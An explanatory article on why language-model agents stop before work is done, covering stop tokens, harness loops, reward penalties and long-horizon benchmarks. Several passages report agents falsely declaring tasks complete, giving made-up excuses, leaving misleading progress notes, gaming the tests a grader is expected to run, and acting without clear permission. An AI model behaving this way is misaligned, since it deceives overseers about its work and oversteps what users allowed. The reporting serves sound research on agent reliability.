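# Training language-model agents to keep working: why they stop, how they are made to persist, and what can go wrong

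## What does it mean for a language-model agent to keep working?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out a task in steps. The model requests an action, such as opening a file or running a test. A surrounding program performs the action and returns the result, and the model then makes its next request. People now give agents software projects, office work and research, some of which lasts for days. An agent may be able to do every part of such a long job and still stop too early.

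Suppose a developer asks an agent to migrate 100 source files from an old software library to a new one. The agent converts 30 files correctly, writes that the migration is complete, and stops, although nothing crashed and the other 70 files were no harder. This is premature stopping, which means ending a task while required work remains that the agent could still do. The opposite fault is over-persistence, which means continuing after the task is complete, or after further effort has stopped being worthwhile or permitted. For example, an agent might rewrite files outside the project to make a test that keeps failing pass. Developers counter premature stopping with programs that check the work and send the model back to it, and with training that rewards completing long tasks, but either remedy can cause over-persistence.

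### The stop token

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a punctuation mark or a piece of a word. *How LLMs Know When to Stop Talking?* (Bouchard) gives the example of "unbelievable", which might split into "un", "believ" and "able". The model reads all the tokens so far and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software that runs the model draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

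Left alone, this would go on for ever. The vocabulary therefore includes a stop token, a special entry that stands for no visible text, and generation halts when the draw lands on it. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, prove that each step is equivalent to two draws in a row. One settles whether to stop or continue; if the result is to continue, another picks the token. Write *p*ₜ for the probability of stopping at step *t*, given everything written so far. The probability that the text is still going after *n* steps is then

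(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

Training sets these stopping probabilities just as it sets the probabilities of ordinary words. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a model at the Chinese company Baidu whose score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, fell by almost 47% during further training. The model often produced the right answer but then kept writing, because a setting had mistakenly excluded the stop token from the errors that training corrects. Fixing the setting, with the data unchanged, raised the score from 25.14 to 66.44, higher than before the faulty training began. This model, at least, could lose the tendency to stop after solving a problem while keeping the ability to solve it.

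What a stop token marks depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) follows the usual recipe of putting an end-of-text token after each document and joining the documents into one continuous stream. A model with only this training, called a base model, has learned where documents end, which is different from learning where an answer ends. Popular explanations tend to blur the two. Bouchard writes that training texts typically conclude with the token, which describes pretraining, and that the model therefore places it after "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France, which is the end of an answer.

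A base model given a question continues the document that the question seems to begin. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3, an early model, was trained to predict the next word of internet text, while users wanted it to perform tasks. In OpenAI's example, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and instead wrote more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable way to continue a document, since a page that contains one such exercise may well contain several.

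Chat training, also called instruction tuning, teaches a model to give one reply and hand back control. The training examples label which text comes from the user and which from the model. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that after enough examples, the labels alone lead the model to treat the user's text as a question and complete the sequence with an answer. OpenAI collected demonstration replies written by people, had people rank several of the model's own replies, and trained the model to produce replies like those ranked higher. This took less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining, yet people preferred the replies of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

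The two kinds of ending can have separate tokens. According to Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation, only the base models generate the end-of-text token, and the chat models end a finished reply with an end-of-turn token.

### The agent loop

A chatbot can hand back control after every reply. An agent has to pause for the result of each action and then carry on, and the program that makes this possible is the harness. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, a survey of systems that carry out digital work, treat an agent as a model and a harness together. The model proposes actions. The harness assembles the text that the model reads, runs the tools, manages memory and recovers from errors. Its core is short:

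```
history = instructions + list of tools + "Migrate these 100 files"

repeat:
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history

    if reply contains a tool call:
        result = run the tool
        add result to history
    else:
        return reply to the user      # end of turn
```

In the migration, the model's first reply might be a call to a tool that lists the files. The harness runs the tool, adds the list to the history and calls the model again. Later replies call tools to read a file, edit it and run the tests. The loop continues as long as each reply contains a tool call. After the thirtieth of the 100 files, the model writes that the migration is complete and doesn't call a tool, so the loop ends. The harness doesn't check whether any files remain. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's Copilot coding agent, calls the harness "purely mechanical" because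 the model's output alone determines whether another pass follows.

A model also stops generating when it calls a tool. According to Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*, the application then runs the tool and appends the response, and the model resumes generating. Meta provides an end-of-message token for such pauses, but in some configurations a tool call ends with the end-of-turn token instead, so a harness has to check for the tool call itself. An agent's turn therefore ends when the model emits its stop token without having called another tool. This doesn't necessarily mean the agent has succeeded. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, Bolin (2026) notes that the final message may also be a question for the user.

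The word "turn" has two uses. For Bolin, a turn covers everything from the user's message to the agent's closing message, however many tools the agent calls in between. GitHub and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, call each pass through the loop a turn. The migration is one turn by OpenAI's definition and perhaps a hundred by Anthropic's. The phrase "end of turn" follows OpenAI's usage.

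An agent can stop after any pass, so even a small chance of stopping each time adds up over a long task. If the agent needs one pass per file and has a 2% chance of ending its turn after each, it will get through 30 files without stopping about 55% of the time, and through 100 files about 13% of the time. In practice, the probability isn't constant, because it depends on the history. For example, Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* warns developers against adding their own text after each tool result, because the history then shows the user speaking after every result, and Claude may end its turn to fit that pattern, sometimes with an empty reply.

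### Where the harness can intervene

Besides passing messages along, a harness can intervene just before a tool runs. Anthropic's harness checks each call against permissions the developer sets. It also supports hooks, which are small programs that run at fixed points in the loop and can block or change a call. When a call is rejected, the run continues, and the model receives the rejection as the result of its tool call. It then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. This choice matters a good deal when the agent is not supposed to get around the restriction.

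The harness can also stop a model that would otherwise continue, by capping the number of passes or the amount spent. Without a cap, the loop runs until the model finishes on its own. A cap that is too tight leaves work unfinished. In Anthropic's example of an agent repairing three failing tests, a limit of two passes would have stopped the agent before it edited anything. A developer who finds 70 unconverted files therefore needs to know how the run ended. Anthropic's software gives a reason for each stop, such as a natural end of turn, a reply that hit its length limit, or a refusal, and it reports a breached cap as an error. Only the natural end of turn reflects the model's own tendency to stop.

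Finally, the harness can decline to accept the end of the turn. This takes a small change to the last branch of the loop:

```
    else if the work passes the check, or a limit is reached:
        return reply to the user
    else:
        add "Some files still use the old library. Continue." to history
```

The added message is necessary because Claude has already treated the work as done and, Anthropic warns, will do so again if a developer sends its finished reply back unchanged. GitHub's agent has an autopilot mode for unattended work that uses a simple version of this device. The model has to call a special tool to mark the task as complete. If the loop ends without that call, the harness inserts a message in the user's name, telling the model that it is not done until it has fully completed the task, and restarts the loop. The harness sends no such message in ordinary interactive use.

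GitHub's arrangement separates the loop ending from the model declaring the task complete. Neither establishes that 100 files now use the new library, because the agent in the example would declare the task complete after 30. A completion check is a test, rule or second model that must accept the work before the agent may finish, and in this example it has to examine the files. Xu and colleagues point to AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a phone, where sending a message counts as complete only once the message is in the phone's database.

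### Context, rollouts and rewards

The loop above sends the entire history to the model at every pass, and the history keeps growing. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens that one call can hold, input and output together. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the history, once it passes a set length, with something shorter that represents what has happened. Bolin describes how users of OpenAI's agent at first had to type a command to compact the history, and how the agent later did it automatically.

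Compaction loses some information, and Anthropic cautions that this may include specific instructions from early in a conversation. It advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts into every request. In the migration, a summary might record that the agent converted a folder of files and that the tests pass, but omit the 70 files in other folders. The model would then continue from a summary that is accurate but describes a smaller job than the one it was given.

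One complete run, from the first prompt to the final stop, is a rollout or trajectory. Xu and colleagues write the run and its assessment as two separate steps:

(*T*, *E*₀) → (*τ*, *E*ₜ, *O*ₜ)

*S*ₜ = *V*(*T*, *E*₀, *τ*, *E*ₜ, *O*ₜ)

Here *T* is the task and *E*₀ is the starting workspace, which in the example is the 100 old files. The run produces a sequence *τ* of actions and results, a changed workspace *E*ₜ and an outcome *O*ₜ, which includes the converted files and the agent's report. The verification *V* then compares all of this with the task's requirements and gives the assessment *S*ₜ.

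Reinforcement learning (RL) uses such assessments to train the model. The developer runs the model many times on the same task, gives each rollout a numerical reward, and makes the choices in high-scoring rollouts more probable and those in low-scoring rollouts less probable. The reward may be given only at the end, for example 1 if every file uses the new library and the tests pass, and 0 otherwise. It then applies to every token in the rollout, including the stop token. If some attempts finish the migration and others stop at file 30, training lowers the probability of stopping there. If none finishes, all the rewards are 0 and training cannot favor one attempt over another. If the verification checks only the agent's report, a false claim of success receives the full reward. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

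### Three meanings of "long-running"

People call an agent long-running when its model can complete long tasks, when its process stays active for a long time, or when the model tends not to give up. An agent can have any one of these properties without the others.

The length of task that a model can complete depends on its ability. The research organisation METR tracks this with the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) reported in April that the time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A model with an eight-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person eight hours in a fraction of that time.

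Clock time is how long the agent's process runs, and it depends heavily on the harness. Osmani cites internal tests at Anthropic in which a Claude model coded autonomously for more than 30 hours; one run produced a workplace chat application of 11,000 lines. But a long run is weak evidence of progress, because an agent could spend a whole night waiting for slow tests or retrying the same failed edit.

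Persistence is the disposition to keep working towards an assigned goal through setbacks. Osmani's list of three meanings doesn't include this disposition, but it does include an agent whose identity and memory outlast any single task. Xu and colleagues use the similar phrase "work persistence" to describe the assignment, specifically whether the agent's responsibility ends when it delivers a result or continues through later stages and events. Both differ from a model's disposition, which can vary between capable models. Osmani reports that Cursor, which makes AI coding software, found a GPT model better suited to extended autonomous work than Claude Opus because Opus tended to stop early and take shortcuts. This was one company's experience with the models of early 2026, but it influenced which model Cursor would choose for each job.

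A score for completed tasks mixes ability with the tendency to keep working, because a model that cannot convert file 31 and a model that never tries both leave the migration unfinished. Simply asking the agent to continue sometimes shows which problem it has. If it then converts the remaining 70 files without further help, it was already able to do so when it stopped.

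## Why do models stop before the work is done?

Researchers and developers have proposed several causes of premature stopping. Most arise from training, and more than one may affect the same model. The evidence is uneven. Controlled experiments show that training with a length limit can teach a model to stop well before reaching it, but the models were trained to write single answers, not to act as agents. Anthropic has also compared how its models behave as their context windows fill up. The remaining explanations are mostly inferences by people who train or use agents.

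### What early stopping looks like

The fullest description comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long autonomous projects. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he reports that Opus 4.5 regularly left out parts of large, loosely specified tasks and then declared the tasks finished. On a small research project that included reproducing a published paper, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report. It tended to skip the harder parts. But when Greenblatt asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not.

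Vague instructions are only part of the reason agents stop early. Greenblatt also gave agents specific criteria for stopping, and they sometimes stopped after checking the criteria and finding them unmet. This happened after a period of little progress, though the agents made more progress when he had them continue. They gave excuses for stopping, such as time constraints that did not exist, or the budget if he had set one. Eventually his harness let an agent exit only after it had written a sentence declaring the work thoroughly complete, and agents sometimes wrote the sentence when it was false.

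A software developer writing for O'Reilly, a technical publisher, had a similar experience with Claude. The developer had ruled that every outstanding fix would go into the current release, but over about six weeks Claude proposed postponing fixes more than a dozen times. In one message it quoted the rule accurately and still listed some fixes as acceptable to defer, so it had not simply lost track of the rule. When the developer asked why, Claude described a self-imposed pressure to deliver quickly. The developer was suspicious of this answer, citing 2023 research in which models gave plausible reasons that left out what had actually influenced them. The excuses that Greenblatt collected deserve the same suspicion. They show that the agent stopped without a good reason, but they don't establish why it stopped.

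Both accounts come from individual users, and Greenblatt says his tasks were unusually difficult and hard to check. But newer models from other companies also stop early. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on simulated business tasks of increasing length. On a task that required completing 81 pages of documentation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 11 and submitted a final answer, having used 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls. When the harness asked for confirmation in neutral terms, the model submitted another final answer without doing any more work. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped early even more often on the longest tasks. In April, Greenblatt had estimated about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and he was more confident of this for unjustified stopping than for exaggerated reports.

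### Single replies and short tasks

Demonstrations in chat training end once the question is answered, so the model learns to stop after text that looks like a finished answer. In an agent loop, a progress report can look like one. Suppose a model still has files to convert but pauses after the thirtieth to report that 30 are converted and the tests pass. If it follows the chat pattern, it will probably produce the end-of-turn token next, which ends the run.

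The developer writing for O'Reilly found some support for this by asking a fresh Claude session to review the transcript. Its review described every reply as a complete handoff, with the next action waiting for the user's approval. Chat training would produce replies like these, but one model's review of another session can't establish where the habit came from. Anthropic warns that Claude may end its turn if developers add text after every tool result. This is better evidence because it links stopping to a particular pattern in the conversation history.

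Training on agent tasks should weaken the habit, since successful runs there contain many tool calls. But those tasks may still be much shorter than the ones people assign. If most successful training runs end within 50 passes through the loop, the model gets a lot of practice at stopping by then and almost none at continuing after pass 500. One reader of Greenblatt's observations extended the argument to pretraining, where most documents fit in the training context window and short ones probably far outnumber long ones.

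*SkillHorizon* offers indirect evidence. Its documentation tasks require much the same procedure for each page and range from 6–10 pages to 52–105 pages. Gemini 3.8 Flash met 99% of the individual goals on the shortest of these tasks and 33% on the longest. A model that can carry out the procedure for eight pages can presumably do it for a ninth, although longer tasks also have more dependencies to track. However, the experiment varied the length of the test tasks, not the training tasks. A direct test would train one copy of a model on short tasks and another on long tasks, then compare when they stop.

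The harness also makes a large difference. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 50 finance tasks in two harnesses, and it completed 9 in the main experiment's harness and 42 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One possible reason is that the model was better suited to its own company's harness, but the tools, the route to the model and the handling of context also changed, so the comparison can't separate these effects. Still, a model's rate of early stopping in one harness may be a poor predictor of its rate in another.

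### Penalties on length and cost

Running a model costs money, and long answers are often no better than short ones. Developers therefore sometimes subtract a penalty for length from the reward in reinforcement learning. A simple version for an agent would be

reward = *A* − *cn*,

where *A* is 1 if the grader accepts the work and 0 if it doesn't, *n* is the number of passes through the loop, and *c* is the charge for each pass. Let *q*₀ be the chance that the grader accepts the work if the agent stops now, and *q*₁ the chance if it continues for *k* more passes. Continuing raises the expected reward only if

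*q*₁ − *q*₀ > *ck*.

In the migration, suppose that each file takes one pass and *c* is 0.002, so converting the 70 remaining files lowers the reward by 0.14. If the grader requires all 100 files, *q*₀ is 0, and continuing raises the expected reward only if the agent has more than a 14% chance of converting everything correctly. An agent with a 10% chance would get a higher expected reward by stopping at file 30. The user would still want it to continue, because they would be glad to have even 60 of the remaining files converted.

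Greenblatt suspects that something like this happened to the Claude models. He wants agents to keep working for small gains, but training may have rewarded them for stopping once gains became small or hard to measure. They could keep this preference even when explicitly told to continue. He infers the penalty from the models' behaviour rather than from any account of how Anthropic trained them.

Length penalties are common, at least for models that reason at length before answering. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes them as a primary strategy for making reasoning efficient. In the simplest version, a short correct answer gets a higher reward than a long correct one. Some teams also guard against excessive shortening. One applies the penalty only to correct answers or switches it off when accuracy drops, and another limits the reward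 for brevity to prevent "length collapse" early in training.

The best controlled evidence comes from *DLER* (2025), a study of reasoning models trained with a hard limit of 4,000 tokens. In one training run, the model's answers settled at about 2,000 tokens. Many hard problems earned no reward on any attempt, so the model learned mainly from easy problems it could already solve briefly. The researchers then used dynamic sampling, which balances the problems that contribute to training. The model's answers again shortened at first, but later lengthened until they reached the limit. Since the limit was the same in both cases, the early plateau depended on which problems the model learned from.

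If the same thing happens with agents, adding long tasks to the training set may not be enough. Until the model sometimes succeeds at them, the short tasks it can complete will continue to influence when it stops. But the finding may not apply to agents, because *DLER* measured the length of one answer and an agent chooses whether to stop many times during a run.

Some penalties in agent training do little to discourage long runs. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) describes one for coding agents that lowers the training signal for each overlong reply except the last, with the largest deduction for replies over 2,048 tokens. An agent can avoid this penalty by writing shorter replies, without finishing sooner. A penalty for each tool call is closer to what Greenblatt has in mind. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty of this kind early in training may lead models to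 avoid tools altogether. Since a reply without a tool call ends the run, a model that avoids tools would also tend to stop. However, this warning is a criticism of earlier methods, not an experimental result about early stopping.

### Running out of context

A context limit can work like the hard cut-off in *DLER*. Suppose a training harness has no compaction, so a run ends when the context window is full. An agent cut off in the middle of an edit may get no reward, while one that wraps up slightly earlier can submit something. Training would then favour wrapping up as the window fills. The habit could carry over to a harness with compaction, where the agent could safely continue.

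Anthropic confirmed part of this account in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5. It reported that training runs reach the context limit more often as models become more capable, so it trained Haiku 4.5 with precise information about how much of the context window it had used. The model learned to wrap up when the limit was near and to persist when it was further away. Anthropic says this and other measures were effective against agentic "laziness", its term for stopping prematurely, giving incomplete answers or cutting corners. The document gives no figures for the improvement and doesn't separate the effect of the context information from that of the other measures.

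An earlier Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, began to wrap up work as it approached what it treated as its context limit, a behavior Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, did not solve the problem on its own. Anthropic had to clear the context window and start a fresh agent with written notes on the state of the work. Compaction also frees space, so a shortage of space alone doesn't explain why only the fresh start was enough. Anthropic's explanation is that an agent continuing from a summary still doesn't have a clean slate.

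Reports on the next model, Opus 4.5, conflict. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour was gone when the company ran Opus 4.5 in the same harness, so clearing the context window was no longer necessary. Greenblatt, however, often saw the model finish just before it ran out of context. Different tasks may explain the difference. Anthropic's harnesses for building applications had the agent implement one feature at a time, while Greenblatt saw early stopping most often when he gave an agent a large task without dividing it up.

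An approaching context limit can't explain every early stop. Opus 4.6 has a window of a million tokens, but Greenblatt found that the problem tended to begin at around 500,000 to 700,000. He suggests that the model may have kept a habit from training with shorter windows. GPT-5.6 Sol submitted its 11 pages before the harness had compacted any context.

### Graders that check only part of the task

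In training, an agent gets no reward for work that the grader doesn't examine. If the grader checks only the 30 files already converted, then *q*₁ equals *q*₀ in the inequality above, and converting the other 70 adds nothing to the expected reward. Without a length penalty, stopping at file 30 and finishing would earn the same expected reward. Even a small penalty, or some risk of breaking files that already work, would make training favour stopping. Partial grading and length penalties may therefore cause more early stopping together than either would alone.

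One of Greenblatt's examples shows how this could happen. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they exercised had not changed, so a grader that ran only those tests would have accepted the work. Greenblatt tentatively guesses that training on tasks that are hard to check rewarded models for skipping parts where failure would be obvious, and for not mentioning the omission. A commenter replied that graders commonly check only part of the task, but said they had been told this.

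An agent may stop once it has done just enough to satisfy the grader it expects. *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* gives an example from Yuqian Fu's work training and testing coding agents. One agent reasoned about which tests the evaluation would probably run, wrote a couple of easy tests of its own, passed them and declared the task done without meeting the real requirement. Agents doing office work did something similar, guessing roughly what the user expected and quickly delivering something that barely met it. Fu doesn't count this as reward hacking, because the agent didn't alter the grader's tests, write expected answers into the code or tamper with the reward.

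Fu attributes the behaviour to reward seeking, a term that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, use for a model's tendency to act on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. This tendency grew during a training run that they studied. Fu also cites an OpenAI study in which the rate at which a model remarked that it might be in an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests but stayed at zero on capability tests, which are more like ordinary coding tasks. The lack of remarks on capability tests weakens the link to early stopping, although a model might suspect an evaluation without saying so. Fu calls reward seeking the root cause but also writes that the reason for the behaviour is "still unclear". Forcing the agent to continue, or giving it better demonstrations to learn from, helped a lot.

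Some agents may just check their work badly, with no particular grader in mind. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which tested agents on long command-line tasks, found that they often ran out of time, and that those that chose to finish early had frequently failed to verify their work properly. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested how the standard for stopping affects agents by starting them from unfinished work. With an ordinary controller, 40 of 66 runs ended prematurely. When the controller required evidence of completion, none of 66 did. This is controlled evidence that a loose standard lets agents stop too soon, but it doesn't show how models come to apply one.

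### Loops and misleading notes

Agents sometimes repeat the same failed action over and over. Greenblatt proposes that models trained to escape such loops may have learned to leave anything that resembles one. That could include legitimate work, such as converting dozens of similar files or making several failed attempts to fix a difficult bug. He has sometimes seen agents apparently trying hard to avoid loops, and many of the stops he describes came when progress had stalled. But a length penalty would also encourage agents to stop when progress stalls, so the timing of the stops doesn't show which explanation is right.

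When several agents work on a project in turn, one agent can lead the next to stop early. Greenblatt has seen an agent finish its own part and then write in the shared notes that the whole project was complete and in excellent shape. Later agents kept believing the notes, sometimes despite evidence to the contrary. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes a related failure that didn't need a false statement in the notes, in which an agent that joined a project late would see that earlier agents had made progress and declare the job done.

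Greenblatt says he doesn't know why agents tend to mislead one another into thinking that the work is finished, rather than that a great deal of it remains. A possible explanation is Anthropic's finding that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently even when it is mediocre. If their notes are too positive, later agents will overestimate progress more often than they underestimate it. A separate reviewer doesn't automatically correct this. In Anthropic's early trials, Claude identified real problems as a reviewer, then persuaded itself that they were minor and approved the work.

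### Small chances over a long run

An agent could also stop early without any preference for stopping. If it has a 2% chance of stopping on each pass, as in the earlier example, its chance of getting through 200 passes is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. To raise that to 90%, the chance of stopping would have to fall to about 0.05% per pass, or one in 1,900.

A model can stop too early even if it is equally likely to err in either direction. Suppose a task needs 200 passes, and after each pass the model has a 2% chance of misjudging whether the work is complete. It would stop too soon in about 98% of runs. In the few runs that reached the end, it would continue unnecessarily only 2% of the time. This selection effect arises because a mistaken decision to stop ends the run, however many times the model has correctly decided to continue, while a mistaken decision to continue adds one pass and can be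 corrected at the next.

Greenblatt tentatively doubts that unreliable judgement explains most of what he saw. Agents often stopped early even when he had explicitly told them to be very thorough, and he hadn't seen them be wildly over-thorough, as he would expect if it did. The second reason is weaker, since excessive thoroughness is harder to notice than stopping early. He also reports that Opus 4.6 wasted time on unproductive steps when he gave it a very thorough checklist. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of long exploration tasks, found that some models submitted their results too early and others too late. A stronger objection is that some agents checked the stopping criteria, correctly found them unmet and stopped anyway.

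Other users have found Claude too quick to act. A developer of weather-forecasting models, responding to Greenblatt, said they had asked Opus 4.6 to prepare a script for them to run on another machine, and the model started to launch it as well. Another agent based on Opus 4.6 proposed rerunning an analysis and asked whether the plan sounded good. The developer replied, "bye for now I'm busy", and the agent took this as permission to go ahead. The developer acknowledged that neither instruction was entirely clear, but suspected that companies had made newer models too eager to act by training agents so hard not to give up.

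If that is right, training against early stopping has not eliminated the problem, since Greenblatt still saw Opus 4.6 leave large tasks unfinished. The model stopped early when a long task was going slowly, but acted without clear permission when a short exchange suggested an obvious next step. Training that makes a model more willing to act in short exchanges may therefore do little to keep it working hundreds of thousands of tokens into a difficult project.

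## How often do agents stop too early, and how is this measured?

Most benchmarks report a pass rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes. On a long task, a pass rate doesn't distinguish between three kinds of failure. In the file migration, an agent might announce that it has finished after converting only 30 of the 100 files. It might still be converting file 80 when the time limit expires. Or it might convert all 100 files but break a shared component at file 12, so that nothing works. All three runs score zero, although the agent stopped too early only in the first.

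To tell these failures apart, an evaluator has to record why each run ended and how much of the work was correct by then. In the few studies that do this, the rate of early stopping varies widely with the model, the task and the harness.

### How small errors compound

An agent can fail most long tasks even if it rarely makes a mistake. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that one error ruins the run. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate *s* and solving for *n* gives the number of steps that the agent can complete at that rate:

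*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

For a success rate of 50%, an agent with *p* = 0.99 can complete about 69 steps, and an agent with *p* = 0.999 about 693. For a success rate of 80%, they can complete only about 22 and 223 steps. The two agents would look almost equally good on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short benchmarks can make progress appear to slow down even while the length of task that models can complete is growing quickly.

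Early stopping compounds in the same way, which is why the migrating agent with a 2% chance of stopping on each pass finished all 100 files only 13% of the time. If each pass also carries a 1% chance of an error that ruins the run, the completion rate falls to about 5%. Removing the errors would bring it back to 13%, while removing the early stops would raise it to 37%. A developer who knows only the 5% completion rate can't tell which change would help more.

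Sinha and colleagues designed a task that measures only errors. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs many common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the experimenters supply a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model needs no plan or outside knowledge, and it can't end the task early because the experimenters decide how many turns there are.

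All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they answered without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would give about a 50% chance, so the model must have become less accurate as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history was fully correct, which suggests that length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text tends to follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. Very large models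 largely stayed accurate when a long history was correct, but still did worse when it contained errors. Errors in the history did not have this effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Self-conditioning makes errors cluster, so the formula's assumption that they are independent fails. The formula is also too pessimistic when an agent can repair its mistakes. For example, a coding agent that sees a test fail may fix the fault and lose only some time.

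Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, point out that a wrong early choice can also steer every later search in a run and lead the agent to a coherent but incorrect answer. They ran a Llama model ten times on each of 100 research questions. It answered 64 correctly every time and 23 incorrectly every time, so whether a run failed depended much more on the question than on chance errors along the way.

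Reasoning also allowed models to complete far more steps in a single reply. When asked to look up and add many numbers at once, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could handle 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,800 steps, and Claude about one in 1,900. But these models date from 2025, and a model can split a long sum into parts, which it can't do with most agent tasks, so the step counts are weak evidence of how long an agent can work on a software project.

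### Timeouts and early exits

On a realistic task, an agent can stop at any point and usually has a time limit. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (July 2026) gives agents 90 minutes for each of 46 command-line tasks, such as reproducing a published experiment or repairing a program that analyses climate data. A grading program scores several parts of each task separately and combines the scores into a reward between 0 and 1. A reward of at least 0.95 counts as a pass.

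The 17 models passed an average of 6.4% of the tasks, and the best, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3%. Most of the failed runs made partial progress. Of all runs, 63% earned a reward between 0.05 and 0.95, and 31% earned less than 0.05. GPT-5.5 passed 15.2% of these tasks, compared with 78.2% in the same harness on Terminal-Bench, an established benchmark of shorter command-line tasks. Length alone may not explain the drop, because the individual steps of the longer tasks may also be harder.

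*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* also breaks down how 660 failed runs ended. In 79% of them, the agent was still working when time ran out. In 19%, the agent chose to finish, and in 3% the harness failed. The pass rates imply 732 failed runs, so this breakdown probably comes from an earlier set of 15 models.

Running out of time was thus about four times as common as stopping early. But the time limit hides some early stopping, because an agent cut off at 90 minutes might otherwise have stopped early at 100. The timed-out runs were far from complete, with average rewards between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. Many of these agents would have needed hours more, and some would presumably have stopped before finishing.

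The agents had earned very different rewards when they exited voluntarily. Kimi K2.6 had earned an average of 0.11, while its successor for coding, Kimi K2.7 Code, had earned an average of 0.51. In 14 of the 124 exits, the agent had earned at least 0.75, and the paper calls these "false finishes". Half of them came from a single task, advising on four legal matters using about 600 documents, where seven different models stopped with rewards between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left.

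When seven models stop at nearly the same point, something about the task probably makes the work look finished. The benchmark's design makes this more likely, because the visible tests cover only simple examples, while most of the reward depends on harder, hidden cases. Some agents therefore stop early because they mistakenly think the work is complete, not because they choose to leave it unfinished.

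A timeout is also ambiguous, because a model that works efficiently and has no tendency to stop can still run out of time if its provider runs it slowly. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) doubled the time limit to three hours, and 42% of the successes came after the first hour. Tencent's model hy4 typically needed only 58 steps to solve a task, fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol, but each step took 141 seconds, so it completed fewer than 80 steps in three hours. It ranked fourth and would have ranked ninth with a one-hour limit.

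### Claims of completion

Version 2.0, published in October 2026, has 77 tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 48.1% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 41.6% and Kimi K3 22.1%. Across all 15 models, 16.8% of runs passed.

In the new version, whenever an agent claims to have completed the task, the harness runs the grader and sends the agent back to work if it failed. A premature claim no longer ends the run, but its timing shows when the agent would have stopped in an ordinary harness. GPT-6 Astra typically made its first claim after 7 minutes, although its successful runs typically took 24 minutes. On tasks it never solved, it claimed completion an average of 24 times. At the other extreme, several models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6, often worked for at least an hour and a half before their first claim.

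Overall, 92% of the claims came from runs that never passed. This figure doesn't measure the rate of early stopping, because a run that never passes can contain dozens of claims, while a successful run needs only one correct claim. Failed runs therefore have far more weight in the count. The harness may also encourage premature claims. An agent loses little when a claim is rejected and learns that the work is not yet right, so it could reasonably use claims to test its work.

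GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7 of the 46 tasks in the first version and 14 of the 47 in version 2.0, which kept the original tasks and added one. Sending the agent back to work may have contributed to the increase, but Li and colleagues also doubled the time limit and repaired faults in the tasks and the harness, so the comparison can't separate these effects.

Continuing usually did more good than harm. The average reward rose from 0.29 after 30 minutes to 0.43 by the end of the run. Most of the 65 runs whose reward fell were on games or puzzles, where a later move can undo earlier progress. However, the third hour accounted for 51% of the estimated spending and only 21% of the successes.

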